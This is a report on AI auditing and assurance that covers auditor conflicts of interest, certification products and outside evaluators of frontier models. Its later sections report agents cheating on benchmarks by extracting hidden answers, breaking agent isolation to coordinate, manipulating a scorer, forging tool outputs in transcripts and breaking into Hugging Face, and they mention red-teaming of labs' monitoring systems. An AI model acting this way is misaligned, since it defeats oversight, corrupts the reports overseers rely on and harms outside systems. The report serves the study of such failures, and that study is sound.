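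Psychological research shows that people with a stake in an answer pay more attention to facts that support the conclusion they want and examine inconvenient facts more critically. Professionals do this too. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports experiments in which affiliation with an interested party influenced people's private judgements as well as their public statements, even when they had clear incentives to be objective. The participants apparently believed their own biased assessments.

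Moore and colleagues also give a hypothetical example of how small compromises can grow. In the first year, an auditor lets a borderline accounting practice pass. The next year the client goes a little further, and objecting would mean admitting the earlier decision was a mistake. By the third year the auditor approves a clear violation, hoping the client will fix it before the next audit, and by the fourth both are hiding what they did. The example fits the finding that factory auditors reported less on return visits.

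Psychology research has also found that people are more willing to approve someone else's biased proposal than to make one of their own. Financial auditors mostly approve or reject figures that the client has prepared. An AI auditor who reviews a client's test report is in a similar position, and may accept a doubtful result that they would not have produced themselves. An auditor who runs the test has to produce a result independently. This does not remove all bias, because the auditor still decides what to test and which results count as serious.

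If most bias is unconscious, heavier penalties will not work as well as the model predicts, since auditors cannot weigh a risk they do not see. Investigators will also rarely find an email that proves bad intent. Moore and colleagues therefore favour changes to the relationship between auditor and client, such as requiring companies to change audit firms on a fixed schedule. They add that people think more self-critically when they must justify their work to a respected expert whose opinion they cannot guess in advance. A client who wants a clean report does not meet that condition, because the auditor already knows what the client wants.

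It is hard to say how much of the problem in real audits is unconscious. *Ethical Dilemmas in Auditing* (2009) also attributes it mainly to unintentional bias, but relies on a hypothetical scenario given to eighty experienced auditors. In Gujarat, the cluster of readings just below the limit and the very low prices suggest deliberate fabrication more than unconscious bias. A smokestack reading also leaves less room for interpretation than many accounting questions. Unconscious bias probably matters more when an auditor has to judge whether a problem is serious enough to report.

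### Can reputation keep client-paid auditors honest?

Defenders of the present system reply that auditors have strong reasons to be honest even when the client pays. An audit is worth buying only if investors, customers or regulators believe it. A firm that approves false accounts may lose that trust and face lawsuits, and a large firm has many other clients to lose. On this view, a well-known auditor would lose so much that no single client is worth the risk.

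The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants similarly acknowledges the pressures on auditors but contends that they can be independent enough for others to rely on their work, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence*. Nelson (2006) argued that critics should trust the profession and collect more data before reforming it. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006) replied in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated* that doing nothing was riskier than reform.

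Nelson had a point about the data, since Moore and colleagues acknowledged that they had only indirect evidence of whether a client's power to hire and fire its auditor lowers the quality of financial audits. Companies were more likely to change auditors after a critical report, so the threat of being replaced was real. But studies of whether larger audit firms resist pressure better had conflicting results.

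Moore and colleagues give two main answers to the argument from reputation. First, losing a client is immediate and fairly certain, while a lawsuit may come years later or never. Second, the firm and its staff have different interests. A large firm may hardly notice the loss of one client, but the partner who manages that client's account may have built a career on it.

Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors known for accurate reports could charge more, even in Gujarat. They also suggest that auditors have better incentives in markets with only a few audit firms, where each has more to lose. The New York results are consistent with this, since stations with fewer competitors were stricter. But credit ratings suggest that having few firms is not enough on its own. Bond issuers pay a few large agencies to rate them. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies, one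 paid by issuers and the other by investors, whose ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency appeared to have more business at stake.

The model helps show when the argument from reputation holds. Someone other than the client must be able to discover a missed fault, and be likely to do so soon enough to affect the auditor's decision. The discovery must also seriously harm the auditor, either because injured parties can sue or because future clients need a report that outsiders trust. No single client can be too important to the firm or to the person who signs the report. If buyers want only a certificate and nobody checks it afterwards, an auditor may earn a good reputation by being quick, cheap and undemanding.

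### What carries over to AI

None of these studies involved AI, so their percentages are not estimates of how many faults AI auditors miss. The same incentives apply to AI audits, though their strength varies across the AI market.

Bias audits of hiring tools resemble New York's emissions tests in that small firms compete for the work, the client can switch, and some clients mainly want to satisfy a legal requirement. Outsiders are also unlikely to notice a fault the auditor missed. A rejected applicant sees one decision and cannot tell how the tool would have scored someone younger. Concern for their reputation is therefore unlikely to make these auditors much stricter unless a regulator or researcher repeats some of their tests.

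Concern for their reputation should do more to keep auditors honest when they audit public chatbots and other widely available models. Thousands of users and researchers can try the same model, and an auditor who overlooked an obvious problem may be embarrassed within days. This protection is weaker for models that a company uses only internally. It is also weaker when the company updates its models often, because the auditor can blame a fault on a later version.

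Frontier model evaluators have few competitors, which should make them harder to replace, but they depend on very few companies. METR takes no fees, but its V is still not zero because it could lose its access to models. The factory study measured the effect of the fee itself, so its 8% figure doesn't include the effect of losing access.

Liability may not lead to more testing either. An accounting firm that worries about being held liable, as EY does, can decline the work or sign a narrower statement, and neither uncovers any faults.

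Back-checks could be easier for software than for smokestacks, because pollution can change between two visits but a saved version of an AI model stays the same. A second auditor can run the same inputs through it. The outputs may vary from run to run, so both auditors would need enough runs to compare averages. The company would also have to preserve the exact version and settings that the first auditor tested.

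More accurate AI audits would not necessarily make AI systems safer. Plants in Gujarat reduced their pollution because a regulator read the audit reports and could shut plants down. A company that receives an unfavorable AI audit in private, with no customer or regulator waiting for the result, has less reason to act on it.

AI audits probably differ most from the audits in these studies in who decides what to examine. Gujarat's auditors had to measure a set list of pollutants, New York's stations all applied the same emissions rules, and the factory study counted only types of violation that auditors assessed in the same way everywhere. In AI, the client and auditor often negotiate the scope. A company that expects a bad result from a live test can leave the test out of the contract, and the auditor can then report honestly on everything else. Comparing reported faults, as these studies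 did, would not detect that kind of influence.

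## What do companies buy as AI assurance, and do they ask for live tests?

Most AI assurance on the market checks how a company manages its AI, and the auditor can usually do this without running the system. The main exception is AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents, which are systems that take actions for a user, such as sending emails or changing records. The client's choice of product determines much of what the audit covers.

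### ISO/IEC 42001 certificates

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, roles and routines for governing the AI an organisation builds or uses. A company seeking certification first decides which teams and AI systems the certificate will cover. It then gives the certifier its AI policy, its risk assessments and its assessments of how the AI could affect people. It also lists which of the standard's 38 reference controls it applies and explains why it leaves out the rest.

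The first audit has two stages. In stage 1, the certifier reads these documents and judges whether the company is ready for a full audit. In stage 2, auditors interview staff and sample records to see whether people follow the procedures. They might pick three recent releases and ask for the risk assessment behind each one. The company must deal with any major failing before it gets the certificate. At yearly surveillance visits, auditors look again at part of the management system. Customers see a certificate with the name of the standard and the scope, but no test results.

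One control requires the company to define how it verifies and validates its AI. The company can use its own test reports as evidence, and the auditor does not have to repeat the tests. The maker of the invented hiring tool would probably get its certificate because it has a policy and a signed record of every check, even though its stored CVs have no dates and the check cannot detect the age gap.

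ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, requires certifiers to use auditors who understand both AI and management systems. These auditors are more likely to ask why the stored CVs have no dates, but they still certify the management system, not the tool.

Accounting firms now compete for this work. Schellman sought accreditation because it expected clients to need a way to show that they use AI responsibly, according to Accounting Today's *Schellman takes the lead as an AI watchdog*. O'Bannon (2026) reported in *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard* that Aprio, another US firm, gained accreditation in July 2026.

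### SOC 2 reports

For a SOC 2 report, the client's management describes its service and its controls, and an accounting firm examines them. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the criteria, which arc42's *SOC 2* lists under five headings: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Security is required, and the client chooses which of the others to include.

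In a Type 1 report, the accountant gives an opinion on the design of the controls at one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls operated effectively over a period, which Nexurion's *SOC 2 Type 1 & 2* puts at three to twelve months. The Type 2 report lists each control, how the auditor tested it and any exceptions. The client shares it privately with customers, and there is no certificate or public register.

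These tests concern controls. An auditor might select 25 software changes and check that a second engineer approved each one. This is useful evidence that nobody can swap the model unnoticed, but it reveals little about how well the model works. Sensiba's *AI Accuracy* states that accountants did not design SOC reports to validate an AI system's accuracy or bias. Sensiba, a US accounting firm, has a commercial reason to stress this gap because it sells agreed-upon procedures to fill it. In such an engagement, the client could ask the accountant to recalculate a model's accuracy on a sample of cases. The client would then have a figure calculated by an outsider, but using a sample and a measure that the client chose.

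The AICPA has proposed updating the SOC 2 criteria and is taking comments until 15 January 2027, according to O'Bannon (2026), in *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*.

SOC 2 also has a quality problem. Software vendors sell tools that gather evidence from a client's systems and supply draft policies, and some promise a report very quickly. Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* describes this trend as a threat to the credibility of SOC reports and warns of ethical risks in auditors' dealings with the vendors. An auditor who gets clients through a vendor has a reason not to question the evidence from that vendor's tool.

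The AICPA's Peer Review Board has issued guidance to help reviewers spot poor SOC 2 work. In a notice on its page *System and Organization Controls*, the AICPA says it is also looking into anonymous allegations about the business practices of an unnamed compliance vendor, but it reports no findings. It will act against members if it finds that they broke professional standards, and it refers unlicensed firms to state regulators. Poor work is a risk because a policy copied from a template can look the same on paper as one that staff follow.

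### What the Big Four sell

PwC UK treats AI assurance and testing as separate services. In July 2025, it launched formal independent assurance over clients' "relevant AI controls", carried out under professional standards such as those of the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, which wrote ISAE 3000 (PwC UK, 2025). PwC UK also tests AI systems for accuracy, fairness and robustness, but it classes that work as advice. A client can therefore buy both a chatbot test and an assurance report from PwC. The client can choose whether to fix any faults the test finds, and outside readers of the assurance report may learn nothing from the test.

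The distinction between reviewing documents and testing live systems is less clear in the United States. PwC (2025) offered American clients an independent view of the "integrity, robustness and fairness" of their systems, which might involve running them. It also offered to assess clients' own monitoring and testing procedures, which an auditor could do from records.

KPMG's US services include statistical and performance tests of AI systems and validation of models for accuracy, according to Bramwell (2025), in *KPMG Boosts AI Trust Services with New AI Assurance Offerings*. KPMG sells formal attestation against frameworks such as SOC separately, so a buyer can get a live test but has to ask for it.

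Fear of liability probably explains part of this separation. Another obstacle is that few industries have agreed how accurate or fair an AI system must be, whereas an accountant can compare a control with a written procedure.

Auditors also need permission to look inside a system, which the client may not be able to give. Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier* notes that AI developers rarely let outsiders check their proprietary software. An employer that licenses the hiring tool could let an auditor submit test CVs through its own account, but only the vendor could show the auditor the code or the stored CVs.

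### How AIUC-1 works

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-funded start-up, launched the AIUC-1 certificate for AI agents in 2025. It covers more than 50 controls in six areas: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* contrasts it with ISO/IEC 42001, which covers the management system around an agent but not the agent's behaviour.

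A company seeking certification first chooses which agent to certify. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, says companies with several agents typically begin with the riskiest, and the process usually takes four to eight weeks. AIUC's staff collect policies, technical documents and test procedures, identify gaps, and work with the company to close them.

AIUC then runs the technical tests and issues the certificate, while an accredited auditor collects the other evidence and writes the report, according to Schellman, the first firm to take the auditor's role. Sensiba, which has since taken the same role, says the auditor must review production code, configuration and logs. These are stronger evidence than a written policy because they come from the software that customers use.

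The tests simulate attacks and awkward requests. In a prompt injection attack, for instance, someone hides instructions in a document or web page so that an agent reading it will obey them. AIUC draws its scenarios from real incidents and retests the agent every quarter. The full audit takes place once a year.

KPMG bought a certificate for aIQ Capture, an agent-based platform it developed. The platform went through more than 900 tests, a figure KPMG (2026) published in August. The tests covered false statements, high-risk subjects, content safety and prompt injection, among other things. KPMG told CFO Dive that they found no critical or major vulnerabilities.

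A result like that gives an upper bound on the agent's failure rate. If *n* independent tests produce no serious failure, the true failure rate on similar inputs is, with 95% confidence, below about 3/*n*, or one in 300 for 900 tests. The bound is looser for any single risk, because fewer tests cover it. If 150 of the tests had been prompt injections, the bound for that risk would be one in 50, and an attacker can easily try more than 50 times. The tests may be harder than ordinary use, though, in which case normal customers would see fewer failures.

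AIUC-1 comes closer to live testing than the other products, but it has gaps. AIUC does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent, tools and data flows to submit. Zeltser advises buyers to ask which model versions the audit covered, because a certificate for "the agent" may not apply to what they use. Vendors can also meet some of the safety and society controls with documents alone. If the hiring tool were an agent, its resistance to prompt injection would not show whether it marks down older applicants.

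### AIUC's several roles

AIUC writes the AIUC-1 standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. It also helps clients close the gaps it finds. ISO's rules bar certifiers from giving clients this kind of help on systems they certify, but no outside accreditation body oversees AIUC-1. Zeltser compares the arrangement to issuer-paid credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

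AIUC's founders reply that they lose money if a certified agent causes insured losses. In an interview on Zeno.FM's *AIUC-1*, AIUC co-founder Rajiv Dattani and a representative of Schellman argued that insurance through Lloyd's of London gives the tester a stake in accurate results. Most auditors have no comparable stake. In the model of an auditor deciding whether to run one more test, insurance raises *L*, the auditor's loss from a missed fault.

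How far it raises *L* depends on who pays the claims. Lloyd's is a market where groups of investors take on insurance risks. If they bore 90% of the loss from a missed fault, AIUC's average cost of skipping the test, using the earlier invented figures, would fall from $25,000 to $2,500, far less than the $20,000 the test costs. AIUC also has this stake only when the client buys the insurance, and only for harms the policy covers. A rejected job applicant who never learns about the age gap will not make a claim.

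Splitting the work between auditors and AIUC gives AIUC-1 one advantage over New York's emissions tests, where drivers could look for a lenient garage. AIUC does the technical testing itself, so clients cannot choose a different tester. They can choose between the auditors who review documents, and Sensiba became the latest fully accredited one in November 2026 (Sensiba (2026)). Competition between auditors is therefore more likely to weaken the document review than the tests.

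### The AICPA and AIUC offering

In October 2026, the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint assurance product for AI systems and agents, which they described as the first comprehensive independent review of the business risks involved (Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). It combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification. Avani Desai, Schellman's chief executive, confirms that the product includes the quarterly retests. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls the product a promising step, though Schellman stands to earn money from it.

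The SOC 2 examination and the tests could support each other. A Type 2 examination covers how controls worked over several months, while each round of tests shows how the agent behaved at one point in time. If an agent passed the tests in March and failed in June, the SOC 2 evidence might help explain the failure by showing that an engineer changed the model in May without the required approval.

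Readers will need to know who is responsible for the test results. An accountant who relies on a specialist's work in an ISAE 3000 engagement remains responsible for the conclusion. If the accountants in the joint product take the same responsibility, they will have to examine how AIUC designs and scores its tests. If they give an opinion only on the SOC 2 controls and attach AIUC's certificate as a separate document, nobody independent of AIUC will have checked the tests.

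It is too early for sales figures because the offering is still in a pilot phase. The AICPA's Journal of Accountancy expects a full launch in early 2027. Several companies have bought AIUC-1 certificates, including KPMG and the makers of the coding tools Lovable and Cursor. BlackLine, which sells software for finance departments, announced its certificate in November 2026 (Bramwell (2026), in *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*).

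| Product | What the auditor examines | What customers receive | Does an outsider have to run the AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Policies, risk assessments, records, interviews | A certificate for the management system | No |
| SOC 2 Type 2 | Samples showing how controls worked over 3–12 months | An accountant's opinion, with tests of controls and exceptions | No |
| Big Four assurance over AI controls | Controls chosen with the client | An assurance conclusion, if the client shares it | No; testing is usually a separate service |
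| AIUC-1 | Documents, code, configuration, logs and the agent's responses | A certificate and an audit report | Yes, with retests every quarter |
| AICPA and AIUC offering (pilot) | The evidence for both SOC 2 and AIUC-1 | A SOC 2 report and a certificate | Yes, with retests every quarter |

### Singapore's tests of real applications

The largest public exercise in testing deployed applications was Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot. The government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched it in February 2025. They paired 16 specialist testing firms with 17 organisations that used generative AI, according to IMDA. The participants came from ten industries, including finance and healthcare, and from nine countries or territories.

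The organisers' rules, set out in AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, come close to the definition of live testing used here. The tester could not be the organisation that had built or deployed the application. Each exercise had to be a technical test rather than a check of compliance with procedures, and testers had to examine the whole application, not just the underlying model. The application had to be live or due to go live, so some tests may have taken place before release.

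The foundation gives two reasons for testing whole applications, context and complexity. A hospital can tolerate far fewer invented facts than an internal helpdesk can, so a model's general score does not show whether it is good enough for either. An application also usually connects a model to a company's data and existing software, and either of these can fail even if the model works well.

A major difficulty was that the organisers needed human experts at every stage, from designing the tests to interpreting the results (EDB's *Initiative by IMDA, AI Verify Foundation tests AI accuracy, trustworthiness*). For example, a clinician may have to decide whether a summary of a patient's record leaves out something important. This makes a good test expensive, and a client in another industry may need different experts. A certifier, by contrast, can reuse the same standard and much of the same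 checklist across clients.

The foundation published 17 case studies in May 2025, so outsiders can see how the testers worked. IMDA also drafted a voluntary Starter Kit for testing applications. The kit at first covered four risks: false statements, undesirable content, data disclosure and vulnerability to attack (AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*).

The pilot is good evidence that outsiders can test real applications in many industries, but weaker evidence of demand, since the participants volunteered and government agencies brought them together. One of the pilot's aims was to lay the foundations for a viable assurance market, which suggests that the organisers did not think one existed yet. Since July 2025 they have continued to bring participants together through a permanent programme, and OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026) also lists support for such a market among its aims.

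### What buyers and insurers ask for

There is little public evidence on what customers demand, and much of it comes from firms that sell assurance. PwC's *Building trust in your AI systems* lists corporate customers of AI vendors, technology executives, boards and regulators among the groups that want assurance. PwC UK says some companies build trial versions of AI products but hesitate to put them into use. These accounts make it plausible that buyers want reassurance, but do not establish that they want test results.

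Kissin reported that UK government research found more demand for AI assurance in financial services, life sciences and pharmaceuticals than in other industries. Companies in these industries already have to validate models or products for regulators, so they may find it easier to specify a test and understand the result. But "assurance" in this research covers many services, so the demand includes companies that want a review of their policies as well as those that want a live test.

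Vendors' purchases are more informative. Fieldguide, which makes AI software for auditors, added AIUC-1 certification to its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and SOC 2 Type 2 report, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification* (2026). KPMG also obtained its ISO certificate before AIUC-1, so at least some vendors expect customers to want more than a check of how a company manages AI.

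Buyers do not yet seem to require tests, though. BlackLine and KPMG both advertised being the first of their kind to get AIUC-1 certification, which suggests that not every customer requires it. Zeltser says the clearest reason to get certified would be that buyers ask for it, but also recommends it to vendors whose buyers do not, because it lets them frame the conversation about security. More than 250 security executives back the standard, according to Sensiba, but backing it is a much smaller commitment than refusing to buy from vendors that lack the certificate.

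Insurers have a more direct interest, since they pay when something goes wrong. Commercial insurers increasingly consider how businesses use AI when they set premiums and terms (Soupel (2026), in *How AI Risks Can Affect Accounting Firms’ E&O Insurance*), but they can learn much about this from a questionnaire without asking for a test. In 2025, some insurers were already covering losses from faulty AI tools, such as customer service chatbots. AIUC links cover to testing most clearly, because its certificate makes an agent eligible for its insurance. But AIUC designed both products, so its example is weak evidence of what other insurers require.

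Buyers accept certificates partly for practical reasons. A vendor with 200 customers can send the same certificate to all of them, and a purchasing department can check it in a minute without an AI specialist. A test report takes longer to read, and someone has to decide whether, say, a 2% failure rate is acceptable. An employee who approves a vendor with the usual certificate is also unlikely to be blamed if the product later fails.

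For the same reasons, buyers can easily read too much into a favourable report. Desai warns that customers may mistake an assessment that leaves out major risks for a broader endorsement. Zeltser suggests asking for evidence from the latest quarterly retest, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. Even a recent test may not cover a customer's own settings, such as an employer's search filters. That customer would need a test of its own installation, which a vendor's certificate is unlikely to include.

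## What do outside evaluators of frontier models get to examine?

Outside evaluators of frontier models usually run the model themselves, which few buyers of ordinary AI assurance require. Their other access depends on the developer. In 2026 several developers began giving outsiders access to more of their internal records and unreleased systems, on terms that vary considerably.

### Testing a model before its release

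An evaluation before release starts with a contract. Brundage and colleagues note that developers negotiate each one separately and can substantially influence the work's timing, scope and publication. The evaluator also has to keep secrets. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Companies take a risk when they give access. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key to public models in the first and probed METR's publicly accessible systems in the second, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

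For METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI let METR query the final version of the model and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. OpenAI also provided a setup guide for its coding agent and written answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR had more access than a customer gets, but it couldn't examine the model's internal workings. METR gives no figure for how long it tested the model, so readers can't judge how thoroughly it searched for problems.

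METR's main test was a set of software tasks that it uses to estimate a model's "time horizon". A time horizon of two hours means the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on these tasks more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. As a result, the estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating.

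| How METR treats attempts to cheat | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, and METR did not consider any of them robust. Because the live test was inconclusive, METR relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI to conclude that the model could not fully automate AI research.

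METR and OpenAI had an informal understanding that OpenAI would review METR's post about the evaluation only for confidential information, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion that depended on non-public information. METR called the evaluation an excellent step forward but told readers not to treat it as robust formal oversight.

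The system card that accompanies a new model describes the developer's own tests, but its argument may depend on more than those tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 relies partly on the claim that the model is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had already assessed Fable 5 as posing very low alignment risk, which is the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions. An outsider who tested only Opus 5 could check only part of that argument.

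Governments also get early access to models by agreement. According to Insurance Journal's *Microsoft, Google and xAI to Give Government Early Access to AI Models* (2026), those three companies joined OpenAI and Anthropic, which had made agreements with the US government in 2024. Officials want to find threats such as cyberattacks and military misuse before the models are widely used. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* credits government evaluators with deep expertise in cybersecurity and intelligence analysis.

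### Internal models, monitoring systems and risk reports

Developers often use models internally for some time before releasing them, and some are never released. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies had the means, motive and opportunity to cause harm deliberately. According to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote a private report for each company, which could then decide what non-public evidence METR might disclose. METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions.

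Companies that run agents internally rely on monitoring to catch misbehaviour. A METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems. Later, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's. METR says both exercises found new vulnerabilities. A reviewer who read only the monitoring policies would probably have missed them.

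METR also reviews documents. In May 2026, METR (2026) assessed a section of Anthropic's February Risk Report on the danger of AI automating research, and found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic proposed changes, and METR wrote an updated review that covered them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) lists the evidence it used, some of it carried over from an earlier review, including five passages missing from a public report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. This material let METR examine an argument that ordinary readers saw only in part, but METR could not establish from the documents alone whether Anthropic had left anything out.

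### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to analyse the agents' behaviour. Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR did the work with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who was under contract to METR. They published their findings on 26 August in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

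One team of outside evaluators worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total and had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance, according to Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, a set of experiments on what auditors need. The original plan was for two days. OpenAI invited the team back twice to review more data and run more experiments, according to the full report, which readers quoted in the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*.

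The team received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, including their raw reasoning, and a copy of more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged. It could not query HPIM, the investigators' name for the unreleased model responsible for most of the activity. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted HPIM after the incident, and stated that its own researchers could not use it either. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity. The investigation was therefore mostly a review of records, though unusually raw ones, and nobody could rerun HPIM in the same situation with different instructions to see whether its behavior changed.

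The scope was also narrow. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) lists as out of scope how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach went, and how good OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were. Nearly all the data came from 7 to 13 July, although by OpenAI's account, agents had used unsanctioned message boards during training since May and continued to compromise the company's own infrastructure after 13 July.

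Within these limits, the researchers reconstructed the incident in detail. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must exploit a flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden string called a flag. Its developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way. On 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible set up a message board in a software cache that other agents could reach. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from each other.

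Within four hours, agents on the board had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags and could cheat on any task. They then wrongly assumed that the automatic scorer would reject a flag if the transcript showed cheating. Over several days, they tried to swap the target programs for easier ones, manipulate the scorer and disguise what their transcripts showed. Some "sacrificial" agents ended their runs early so that others could learn how the scorer responded. About 1,200 agents used the board, and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

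The findings changed the accepted explanation of the attack. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* had relayed OpenAI's early account that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the benchmark. Some did look for solutions, but the reason agents gave most often in their written reasoning was to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it. Better protection of the answers would therefore not remove a model's reason to tamper with its own grading.

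The transcripts were imperfect evidence because the agents under investigation had partly produced them. More than 96 transcripts, over 7% of those in the dataset, contained false tool outputs that made an agent appear to run one command while it ran another. The researchers saw no agent successfully edit the original transcripts, and all the cases they saw were easy to spot, but they could have missed more skilful forgeries.

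Three people on site for six days had at most 18 working days between them, so reading all the transcripts would have meant about 72 long ones per person per day. The team therefore left much of the reading to AI, and OpenAI paid for the tokens, which were worth about $400,000. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* quotes METR's warning that these AI analysts were "often-unreliable". The main one was GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the incident, and METR could not rule out that it lied in some of its analysis. In one case, an AI analyst did not make clear that an agent's misleadingly labelled submission to Hugging Face was malicious.

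OpenAI could redact non-public information, but METR said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions except in the cases METR noted. METR took no payment. One LessWrong commenter still would not call the report independent, because OpenAI could limit future access or stop providing free tokens if it disliked the findings. The commenter praised the researchers' work and blamed OpenAI for the terms. Greenblatt thanked OpenAI for the data and called the arrangement an excellent precedent.

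The published findings are unflattering to OpenAI, which is some evidence that it did not soften them. OpenAI influenced the investigation mainly by setting its scope. METR had argued in July that an investigation should establish what motives drove an incident and how training and deployment had produced those motives. The team answered much of the first question but did not have permission to investigate the second.

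The most serious events may also have fallen outside the agreed dates. OpenAI reports that on 19 July agents read 956 stored secrets and took over active evaluation infrastructure. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that the company hired the security firm CrowdStrike and other advisers to validate key findings. That gives the account some outside support, but no separate report from those advisers is public.

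### Evaluators who work inside the company

In October 2026, Anthropic gave a six-person team from METR access similar to an employee's. The team uses company equipment, workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares the team to examiners who work inside banks. The company had recently signed a White House accord in which AI developers pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it wants outsiders to see the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions.

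Continuing access mainly helps evaluators find things they would not know to ask for. An evaluator with an employee's access might find an internal discussion that contradicts the files the company chose to send, or learn about a failed test that nobody mentioned. The evaluator can also check whether a problem from the last visit remains.

Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture also evaluate Anthropic, but they have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish.

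Three weeks later, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how far AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to tell readers about the redactions, and it added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

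This is a reasonable compromise if readers trust METR, but they can't check its reasoning. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert with the same evidence might have reached a different conclusion. Deeper access may make this problem worse, because the most informative records are often the ones competitors most want to see.

OpenAI's November 2026 agreements with its four embedded assessors, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, set a separate scope for each. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

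| | Anthropic with METR | OpenAI with its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Six people with employee-like access, company equipment and workspace | Differs by assessor; Apollo sends six people for four months, and Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks |
| Scope | METR's assessments of risk at Anthropic | A separate agreed scope for each assessor |
| Publication | METR publishes, and Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish, but OpenAI can request a delay |
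| Redaction | Anthropic can require it, and METR can disclose that it happened | OpenAI can redact confidential information; Transluce can disclose if this meaningfully affects its conclusions |
| Payment | METR takes none | METR and Transluce take none; Apollo normally charges market value |

A company's right to delay publication can make a report less useful even if the company changes nothing in it. If a model goes on sale in March and the evaluation appears in June, early customers will have chosen the model without seeing the results. A delay of a few days to fix a security hole would do much less harm and might prevent an attack.

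Bank examiners work for a regulator with legal powers, and a bank cannot make them leave, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI invited their evaluators and could decline to renew the arrangement. METR can risk that more easily than most evaluators because donors committed about $71 million to it in the six months to August 2026. Long visits may also lead to some of the familiarity seen among returning factory auditors.

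### Staff who talk to evaluators

When outside evaluators work inside a company, much of the benefit comes from talking with its staff. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 has raised doubts about how freely employees can talk to evaluators. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) gives both sides' accounts of the dismissals.

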